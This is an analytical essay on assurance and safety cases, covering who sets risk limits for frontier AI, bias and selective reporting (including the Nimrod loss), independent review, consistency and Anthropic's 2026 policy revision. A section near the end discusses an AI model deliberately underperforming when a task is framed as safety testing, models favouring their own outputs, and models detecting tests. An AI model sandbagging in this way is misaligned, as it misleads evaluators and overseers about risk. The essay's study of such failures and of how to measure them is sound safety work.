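The most practical objection to involving affected groups is the resources it requires. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Fair by design* that teams often neglect the question of how to involve these groups, for understandable reasons such as limited resources and skills. Burr and Leslie answer that effort should be proportionate to risk, and that teams could reuse argument patterns (templates of claims and evidence), some of which stakeholders would help develop. This answer is convincing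 for a small hospital project, but it does not excuse a large developer from involving affected groups when its system could harm many people.

Lack of expertise is harder to deal with. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), some participants doubted whether the public, including the people most at risk, knows enough to give meaningful input. Inductive risk makes it hard to leave the error rate to experts and ask the public only about the limit, so lay members of a panel would need experts to explain the drawbacks of a stricter standard of proof and whom it would protect.

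Consultation can also be a token gesture. Ziosi and colleagues report a related worry about "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing people's values in AI systems leave biases and power inequalities untouched. A reader can check for tokenism by asking whether the consultation came early enough to change the decision, and whether it did change it. A developer that consulted 500 people and changed nothing may have had a good plan, but it should be able to say which objections it heard and why it rejected them.

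Representation remains a problem. A hospital can find its patients, but a general-purpose model may affect people in every country, as well as people not yet born, whom nobody can consult. A panel of a few dozen people cannot speak for the whole world merely because its members come from different places. Habli and colleagues ask for less than Burr and Leslie do. They want a safety case to explain how affected stakeholders or their representatives, such as regulators, may come to accept the trade-offs. Representatives are unavoidable at this scale, but a national regulator answers to one country's citizens. The reply therefore works well for a medical device but only partly for a model released worldwide.

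### A flawless case for a limit the developer chose

Suppose a developer decides for itself that its model may have at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 or more people. It then writes a faultless safety case. The evidence is complete, outside reviewers find no defeaters, and the true chance is one in 2,000 per year.

The case establishes that the risk is below the limit, but doesn't give readers a reason to accept the limit. With the lift, a public code can supply the margin, and a reader who accepts the code can conclude that a lift that meets the requirement is safe enough. Here the developer both sets the requirement and claims to have met it, so readers need some other reason to accept the requirement before they can conclude that the system is safe enough.

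Even if the developer's limit is a good one, the people at risk had no say in it and have no assurance that the developer will not change it later. The same would be true if the developer had chosen one in a million, although they would then have much less to complain about, and a fair panel might have accepted a laxer figure.

At one in 1,000 they have a stronger complaint. Suppose ten developers adopt the same limit and each one's model carries exactly that risk every year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Even if every developer's case were flawless, the 10% would not appear in any of them, because each developer chose a limit only for its own model. Someone has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable, and no single developer is in a position to do that.

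Where no law sets a limit on risk, a developer is free to choose one, but that freedom gives it no authority over the people who bear the risk. Social licence doesn't give it that authority either, because customers' use of the model shows only that they find it useful, and the victims of an attack may never have used it.

If no public body has set a risk limit, a developer that publishes its own has done better than one that publishes none. But having a published limit doesn't justify the top-level claim that the model is "acceptably safe". The developer can make the narrower claim that the risk is below one in 1,000 per year, a limit it chose itself for stated reasons.

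### Who should set thresholds for frontier AI

Real developers have seldom stated a limit as definite as the imaginary one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not specify an acceptable probability. None of the twelve documented a process for setting a tolerance, and nearly all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may have consulted people without recording it, but an outsider cannot tell.

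Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which say what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains that capabilities are easier to measure than risks, for which there is little historical data. This is a good practical reason, but capability thresholds still require a value judgement. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still defines one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that an implicit tolerance is harder for outsiders to scrutinise. The Forum itself says that setting risk thresholds involves "normative tradeoffs" and should follow a discussion among many stakeholders.

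Experts mostly agree that developers should not decide alone what is safe enough. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest average rating.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
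| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Their worry about conflicts of interest had the second-highest average in the survey, at 1.54. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone, because appetites for risk differ between sectors, institutions and countries. It cites an earlier survey in which 51–78% of experts wanted third parties to set these tolerances.

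These surveys measure acceptance among experts, which is closer to social licence than to a justified claim. The sample also shows the problem of representation, since about two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. The conflict of interest is a better argument than the vote, because a developer gains from a lax limit while other people bear much of the risk, even if every expert is content.

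The experts were much less sure how anyone should choose a number. Expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all received mild support, between 0.59 and 0.63. The survey therefore provides some support for a panel choosing the number, but doesn't establish how it should do so. The experts were also neutral, at 0.00, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they distrusted current estimates of risk.

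*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more hopeful about developers, suggesting that industry-led frameworks with explicit thresholds may help the industry reach consensus. Consensus would make the companies easier to compare and might stop them from undercutting one another. But the parties agreeing would have similar interests, so the people at risk would still need some say.

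Even if AI is too new for good risk estimates, a public body could set a provisional limit with a wide margin for error. Poor estimates are a reason to distrust any number, whether a company or a public body chooses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI insights from the AI Action Summit*, published by OECD.AI, records a similar argument in defense of comparisons with older industries, that nuclear power was itself still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

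## Impartiality and the evidence against the claim

Even when the limit on risk is fair, an assurance case's author can choose which evidence to present, and most choose evidence in favour. In SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the working group that maintains the GSN standard concedes that critics who call such cases biased may well be right. The group traces part of the problem to official definitions. The UK's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as a compelling case that an air system "is safe", so an author who finds the system unsafe appears to have failed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a description of the hazards and the measures against them, which doesn't presuppose a conclusion.

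The working group would count a case as successful even if it shows that nobody can yet support the top-level claim. This is sensible, because a hospital most needs to know whether the breathing-tube tool is ready, and a careful case can show that it isn't.

Impartiality means giving evidence for and against a claim the weight it deserves, whoever benefits, so the two sides need not get equal space. If 40 sound trials favour a tool and one badly run trial does not, an author who spent half the case on the bad trial would mislead readers. The working group wants authors to seek both kinds of evidence "with equal vigour", but the weight each side gets depends on what they find.

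### Where bias enters a case

An author may be biased without knowing it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. The SCSC working group describes related habits, such as checking unwelcome evidence much more closely than welcome evidence. Someone who has spent years on a case may also dismiss a rise in failures once the system is in use. The working group distinguishes these unconscious habits from deliberately hiding a bad result, which it calls "a completely different human trait".

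The evidence can be lopsided even if the author is fair-minded. Jia and colleagues left failed extubations out of their data for a good reason, and nothing suggests that they were trying to make their model look better. But a safety case that used their result would still lack data on the patients who matter most, those whose extubation failed.

A conflict of interest comes from a person's situation, so a manager whose bonus depends on approval has one even if she reports every failure. Declaring the conflict tells readers to be careful, but it doesn't restore patients left out of a trial's results, and training on cognitive bias doesn't change who pays the author. It therefore helps to know which problem a remedy addresses.

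### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and entered a bay containing a very hot air duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no component failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that lit it both worked as designed. The danger came from their positions, the sort of hazard a safety case should reveal.

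Three organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the review's executive summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft at its base took part, and very few people there knew that the case existed.

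BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully, later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

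The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the Nimrod safety case that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The case relied on fire detection and suppression in a bay that had neither. It treated the duct as in use only while the engines started, but crews ran it throughout the flight to supply air conditioning. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational fleet had a leak about once a fortnight. If the figure was meant for a whole aircraft, a leak a fortnight would require nearly 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously.

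People widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had fatally undermined the process. The 30-year record was evidence, and an impartial author would have included it. But engineers had added the air-conditioning system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so much of the record came from aircraft with a different design. The record also included warnings, such as a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the case was still under way. An author looking for ways the aircraft might catch fire would have given the rupture more weight than one documenting its safety.

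It's hard to say how much of the failure was due to bias. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, budget cuts and constant reorganisation at the ministry, and a neutral author who never looked inside the bay could have made the same mistakes. Investigators also have the advantage of knowing where the fire started. Still, Haddon-Cave listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases, meaning cases whose authors argue that a platform is safe instead of asking why it might not be.

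### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes further and wants certification of a system to focus on "attempting to show that it is unsafe" (quoted by SCSC). In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so a safety analyst adds something by taking the opposite aim. She also argued that someone told to argue that a system is safe can find supporting evidence for almost any system.

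The working group replies that an author who looks only for faults may be biased in the other direction. This is a fair point about the finished document, which has to support a decision and should include the favorable evidence too. But Leveson is right that the search should be for faults. Tests that the system was bound to pass provide almost no evidence, whereas a failed attempt by capable people who tried hard to break it is strong evidence, because they would probably have succeeded if the system had a serious flaw.

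Few experiments have studied people who write or review safety cases, so most of the evidence comes from similar work. In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (2019), Salman, Turhan and Vegas asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a software specification. The students wrote significantly more tests to confirm that the program did what the specification described than tests of anything else. Time pressure made no significant difference. Students have less experience than safety engineers, but their task was much the same.

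A study of professionals is more worrying. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk of reoffending from the same files on sex offenders. The researchers randomly assigned half to believe they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. The prosecution group gave higher scores on average. Because the assignment was random, lawyers choosing sympathetic experts cannot explain the gap. The participants were trained people using standard instruments to judge a risk, which is close to what a paid safety assessor does.

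### One pass out of five

Selective reporting can mislead a reader even if every reported result is true. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. A developer runs the test once and reports a pass. A pass is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, and a reader should multiply their odds that the system is safe by this likelihood ratio. Even odds become 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the system is safe.

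Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and, if the system passes any of them, reports only one pass. The safety case could then contain the same sentence as if the developer had run a single test. A safe system will almost certainly pass at least one of the five, since 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999. An unsafe system will do so with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.2, and the probability of safety is about 55%.

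A reader who had all five results could judge much more accurately whether the system is safe. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 3, and each failure divides them by 7, because an unsafe system is seven times as likely to fail (0.7 against 0.1).

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One test, passed | 3 | 75% |
| One pass out of five tests, other results withheld | 1.2 | 55% |
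| Five tests, all passed | 243 | 99.6% |
| Five tests, four passed | 11.6 | 92% |
| Five tests, three passed | 0.55 | 36% |
| Five tests, one passed | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A safe system would pass at least four of the five tests about 92% of the time, so a developer with a safe system usually gains by reporting everything. A reader who knows there were five tests should therefore wonder why the developer reported only one, and may reasonably conclude that the truth is worse than 55%. If a developer can publish only one extra number, it should probably be the number of tests, because the reader can't draw this conclusion without it.

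*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) measured the effect in medicine by comparing what drug companies had sent to the American regulator with what appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive.

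One remedy in medicine is to register a trial and its main outcome before the trial starts. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials with American public funding. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain all of this large drop.

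An AI developer could similarly give a regulator a list of planned tests and account for each one in the safety case. But developers often change a model after a failure and test it again, which makes the old failure weaker evidence about the new version. The list would still show how many attempts it took to pass, which matters if the changes were small.

### Writing the objections into the case

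Within an organisation, SCSC recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", encouraging people to play devil's advocate, and requiring authors to include counter-evidence. Some evidence supports the last recommendation. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Telling participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way had it found the opposite reduced their bias considerably, while telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. A compulsory section for counter-evidence makes authors do something similar, so it should work better than a reminder to be objective.

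The evidence for devil's advocates is weaker. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement within a group reduced one-sided information seeking more than an assigned devil's advocate did. A developer would probably learn more from a nurse who already distrusts the tool than from a colleague asked to argue against it.

Several methods let an author include objections in the argument itself. The 2021 version of GSN has an optional "dialectic" extension, which lets an author draw a counter-claim or counter-evidence, connect it to the part of the argument it challenges, and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. In the diagram for the breathing-tube tool, the author would challenge the claim that it seldom marks an unready patient as ready by noting that the test included no failed extubations. The author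 must then answer the challenge, perhaps with a new trial, or leave the claim marked as defeated, whereas in an ordinary GSN diagram the author can omit the problem.

Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole argument around objections. The author lists reasons to doubt a claim, and confidence grows as the author eliminates them. A doubt may concern the claim itself (nurses have seen the tool make this mistake), the evidence (the hospital's records are unreliable) or the step between them (the records are reliable but cover the wrong patients). An author who has eliminated two of three doubts writes 2|3. This is a useful tally of work done but a poor measure of safety, because it counts all doubts equally. If the remaining doubt is that the records cover the wrong patients, 2|3 overstates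 the support for the safety claim.

Assurance 2.0 requires authors to search for defeaters systematically and to record each one and how they dealt with it. An author may also write a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top-level claim. To weigh a piece of evidence, the author asks how much better it fits the claim than the counterclaim, which is the comparison behind the likelihood ratio. NCC Group (2024) points out in its slides that this comparison forces authors to think about defeaters for every item of evidence. Some doubts will remain, and the author has to argue that they are too small to matter.

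All of these methods let the author pick the objections. An author could list only weak defeaters, rebut them all, and produce a case that looks self-critical. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the list with objections from sources the author did not choose, such as incident reports or staff complaints.

There is little evidence that the notations themselves improve cases, and most of it is reports from people who use them. Diemert and Joyce's *Eliminative Argumentation for Arguing System Safety* (2020), for example, describes a practitioner's experience without a comparison group. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that the field needs no more notations or tools, because good practitioners already write compelling cases with the existing ones. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were "yards long", and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". I think the sceptics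 are mostly right. Lord, Lepper and Preston reduced bias with a question and no diagram, so the benefit probably comes from making authors consider the objection, however they draw it.

### Risk cases and what the ministry rejected

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. Engineers at York had similarly advised him that, since no system is absolutely safe, authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority (2014) lists the new name among the other four and gives no reason for the rejection. One guess is that the ministry wanted to avoid confusion, because other industries already used the term "safety case".

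Some writers on AI use "risk case" for a different idea. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases. As in a trial, the developer would argue that the AI system is safe, and someone else would argue that the danger is too great. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases.

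The ministry's decision is hardly any evidence against commissioning a second document from an opponent for AI, because nobody asked the ministry to do that. Haddon-Cave proposed a single document with a new name and better habits. In *Nimrod Review*, his public statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's "new approach to Safety Cases", so the ministry seems to have turned down the name while accepting much of the substance.

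According to SCSC, it doesn't matter whether there are two documents or one, as long as the negative case exists and the person accountable for the risk considers it. But it probably matters who writes the negative case. The experiments on dissent suggest that it will be better if its authors believe it, or at least have something to gain from being right. A developer's own staff may neither believe the negative case about a product their employer wants to sell nor gain anything from being right.

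### Independent reviewers

QinetiQ was nominally independent of BAE, but it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it. Readers learn little from the word "independent" on a title page unless they also know who chose the reviewers, who paid them, what they saw, and whether they could publish an unwelcome conclusion.

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from an experiment on pollution in India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. Under new rules for a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat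 some measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can tell exactly how much each one contributed. Safety arguments are also harder to check than smoke, which a technician can measure again, because two honest experts may disagree about an argument. The result still supports a cheap reform in which developers pay into a fund and a regulator chooses the reviewer. It also suggests that someone should occasionally check the reviewers' work.

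Reviewers need skill as well as independence, because a reviewer who cannot find a defeater is not much better than one who doesn't look for it. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases examined the process and ignored the substance. He also cited the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who observed that organisations often have people who can write a case but nobody who can challenge one. A serious challenge also takes time. The outside team that worked on Google DeepMind's case spent three months on it.

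### Advocates, expert witnesses and prosecutors

A developer might reply that it never promised to be impartial, and that courts often reach the truth even though lawyers openly argue for one side. SCSC grants that, under this legal model, an assurance case that argues only for safety may be acceptable, as long as a separate case tries to show that the system is unsafe.

*Advocates* (1999), by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, gives a good theoretical argument for this view. It considers investigators whose pay depends on the decision and not on how hard they searched. If one investigator looks for evidence on both sides and finds some for each, the findings cancel out, the decision doesn't change and the work goes unrewarded. Two investigators with opposite goals each have a reason to keep searching. An open contest can therefore produce more information than a single neutral inquiry,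 and each side has a motive to expose what the other leaves out.

An adversarial process works only if someone argues the other side and has access to the evidence. For most AI systems, nobody has the job of arguing that the system is unsafe, and an outsider who wanted to would lack the developer's test results, its records and often the model itself. Until someone has both the job and the access, the author has to present the evidence against the claim.

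In English courts, by contrast, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules says that an expert witness's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party that pays. The expert must consider facts that detract from her opinion and, where experts disagree, summarise the range of views. This rule would suit the engineers who run the tests behind a safety case. It suits the developer as a whole less well, because the developer wants approval and could not credibly claim otherwise. The forensic psychologists in the experiment worked under similar professional ideals and still tended to favour their employer.

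The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case's author to a defence lawyer, but notes that the system is not presumed innocent, so the author must prove it is safe. A prosecutor seems a closer match, because prosecutors, like developers, argue openly for one side, carry the burden of proof and control most of the evidence. The law in England and Wales therefore requires prosecutors to disclose material that might undermine their case. It would be reasonable to treat AI developers the same way, letting them argue as forcefully as they like that their systems are safe, provided they disclose everything they found that suggests otherwise.

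### Cases and evidence from AI models

Developers increasingly use AI models to prepare assurance cases. NCC Group describes a tool that uses a language model to help assemble an argument from claims, evidence and possible defeaters (objections to the argument). In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues used language models to find defeaters in existing assurance cases, and some of the suggestions were reasonable and new. Using models to suggest defeaters is fairly safe, because a person can read each one and reject any that are unreasonable.

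The risk is greater when a model drafts the whole case, or produces the evidence for it, and is closely related to the system under assessment, because the two may share blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. Two copies of one model may miss the same flaws, in which case the second review adds nothing. Models can also be poor judges of their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models of the time scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people rated as equally good.

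A model might also do worse work than it is capable of without disclosing it. If its task is to search for flaws, this would make the case overstate safety. Suppose a model searches another system for a dangerous flaw. At full effort, it would find the flaw 80% of the time if there were one, and it never raises a false alarm. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5, which takes a reader from even odds to an 83% probability that the system has no such flaw. Now suppose the model performs worse when the instructions present the work as safety testing, and would find the flaw only 50% of the time. The ratio falls to 2, and the probability should be 67%. An author who doesn't know about the drop would still write 83%.

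The author in this example needs to measure how well the search works. Declarations of interest and a section for counter-evidence wouldn't help, because nobody has hidden or misread a result. One way to measure the search is to plant 20 known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the model finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Another is to describe the same task to the model in different ways and compare the results. A developer can also have people, or a model from another company, repeat part of the search. At a minimum, the assurance case should identify which models wrote the tests, ran them and drafted the argument, and how each is related to the system under assessment.

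## Consistency across claims, audiences and time

Consistency means using the same meanings and standards across claims, systems, audiences and time. Without it, an author can disclose every result and still mislead readers by changing what a word means or by moving a limit after seeing the results. Burr and colleagues do not define consistency, but it has at least four forms, which a reader can check separately.

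### One meaning for each term

Suppose a developer tests a model for the ability to help make a biological weapon and reports that the tests found no dangerous capability. In the summary this becomes "the model has no dangerous capability", and on the cover "the model is safe". The first change needs a warrant that the tests would have found the capability if it existed, and the second needs a warrant that nothing else about the model could cause serious harm. An author who supplies neither claims much more than the evidence supports.

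A reader can test for this by replacing an important term with its definition wherever it occurs. Suppose the developer of the breathing-tube tool labelled test patients "ready" if doctors had taken the tube out within the hour. A high score then shows only that the tool predicts what doctors did, but the safety claim is about which patients can breathe unaided.

The word "safe" probably causes the most trouble. Kaas and Habli note that people commonly think of safety as freedom from harm, while definitions for complex systems tend to focus on risk. They use "safe", "safe enough" and "acceptably safe" as synonyms. This is harmless in a paper that explains the usage, but a patient who reads "safe" in a leaflet may well think nothing can go wrong. People at Burr and colleagues' workshops wanted a shared vocabulary across assurance methods, which would help engineers, but patients would still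 need an explanation of the term.

### One standard for like cases

Suppose the tool did badly in a trial of 40 patients at one hospital and well in a trial of 40 at another. The developer reports both, but dismisses the bad result because the trial was too small and counts the good one as confirmation. The test is to write down the rule that disqualified a study and apply it to every other study in the case. If 40 patients are too few, both trials should be excluded. The developer may have a better reason to discount the first trial, such as faulty monitors, but should then check the monitors at the second hospital too.

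The test also applies across systems. A regulator who demands a trial of 459 patients from one manufacturer but accepts 300 from its rival for the same kind of tool owes the first manufacturer an explanation. Passing the test doesn't guarantee much, though, because an author who accepts every trial, however bad, also treats like cases alike.

### Tailoring and contradiction

Regulators, investors and patients need different versions of a case. The versions are consistent if they can all be true together, along with what each reader would reasonably infer from them. A reader can check this by comparing the versions side by side.

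Suppose the regulator's version reports that the breathing-tube tool wrongly marks 2% of unready patients as ready, that nobody has tested it on patients with a rare muscle disease, and that staff skip the breathing trial for one patient in 20. The developer then drafts a leaflet for patients.

| Sentence in the leaflet | Compared with the regulator's version |
|---|---|
| "The tool sometimes makes mistakes." | Tailoring: omits the 2% but does not deny it |
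| "A doctor makes the final decision." | Tailoring: true, with the details left out |
| "Every patient has a breathing trial first." | Contradiction: one patient in 20 does not |
| "We have tested the tool on patients like you." | Contradiction for anyone with the muscle disease |

Even if the last sentence were deleted, a patient with the muscle disease who reads that the hospital uses the tool for adults would assume that someone has tested it on people like her. The leaflet therefore needs an extra line for her. It can omit the AUC-ROC, because no patient will draw a false conclusion from its absence.

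A developer might tell investors that its tool cuts the time needed to decide on removing a breathing tube to five minutes. That can't be true if the safety argument relies on a breathing trial of at least half an hour. The regulator and the investors each see only one document and are unlikely to notice the contradiction, so somebody has to read both. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers in some circumstances receive a nearly complete risk report and comment publicly on what the company removed from the published version.

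### Limits that come before results

In January the tool's developer decides that the tool may wrongly mark at most 1% of unready patients as ready. In June a trial finds 6 such mistakes among 400 patients, or 1.5%. In July the developer raises the limit to 2% and explains that delay harms patients too, a fact it already knew when it set the 1% limit.

A useful test of a reason for changing a limit is whether it would have justified the same change if the trial had gone well. Suppose the hospital had instead bought monitors that detect failing breathing within seconds, so that a mistaken removal does less harm. That would be a new reason to change the limit, and it would be just as good if the trial had found an error rate of 0.5%. Kaas and Habli allow such changes, since they accept that people can always question a threshold later. A case should therefore give the date of each limit and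 each result, and the reason for any change.

Fixing the tests in advance as well can be a mistake when a technology changes quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explaining that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative. The worry is reasonable, but an author who chooses the tests after seeing the model can more easily choose ones that it passes. A developer could reduce this danger by fixing the limit and the standard of proof beforehand and leaving only the tests open.

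### A stricter standard for claims of safety

By Rudner's argument about inductive risk, a claim that the breathing-tube tool is safe should face a stricter standard than a claim that it is dangerous, because wrongly calling it safe usually does more harm. It may therefore seem wrong to hold favourable and unfavourable results to the same standard.

A claim that a tool is safe enough to release should meet a stricter standard than a claim that it is too risky, but the strictness belongs in the decision, not in the weighing of evidence. Suppose that releasing an unsafe tool does nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one, and let *p* be the probability that the tool is safe. Releasing it does less expected harm when 9(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 0.9. The same rule therefore requires a probability of safety above 90% to call the tool safe enough to release, but only a 10% chance of danger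 to call it too risky.

Anyone who adopts this rule must apply it even when it is inconvenient. A developer must apply it to its own tool as well as its rivals'. The rule also sometimes favours release. If leaving a working ventilator alarm off would do nine times as much harm as switching on a faulty one, a 10% probability that the alarm works is enough to justify switching it on.

Evidence should count equally in both directions. Suppose the tool passes two independent tests, and a safe tool is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each. Even odds of safety become 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. A cautious assessor who multiplies the odds by only 1.5 for each pass gets 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, and still requires 90%. This assessor has applied caution twice, openly in the threshold and invisibly in the weighing of the evidence. If 90% is too low, it would be better to argue openly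 for 95%.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its revised policy describes a real case in which the choice of standard matters. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to argue strongly that it is high. Longer laboratory studies have not settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. Someone who required a strong argument for either conclusion could accept neither, and a company with a product to sell might then release it by default. Under the 90% rule, a weak argument for safety is enough reason to add safeguards, which is what Anthropic did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose a similar burden. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he thinks the release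 of top-tier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do and, separately, stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

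In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as a model that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one year. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures match theirs.

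The company's main reason is that pausing alone could backfire. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

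The critics' case became prominent in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* reports a related charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, but presents it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026).

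Anthropic announced the February revision with its reasons and a change log, so "quietly" is unfair. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also provides a marked-up comparison for each of the four versions that followed by July. Anthropic also rejected the easier course of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could meet them, which would have kept the promise in name while changing what its terms meant.

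The charge about investors does not establish a contradiction either, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable. The company would contradict itself if it assured investors that it had the danger under control and told the public that nobody did. The signatories' deeper complaint is that racing to build something that might escape human control is reckless. They may be right, but a company can be both reckless and consistent, so checking for consistency cannot show whether they are.

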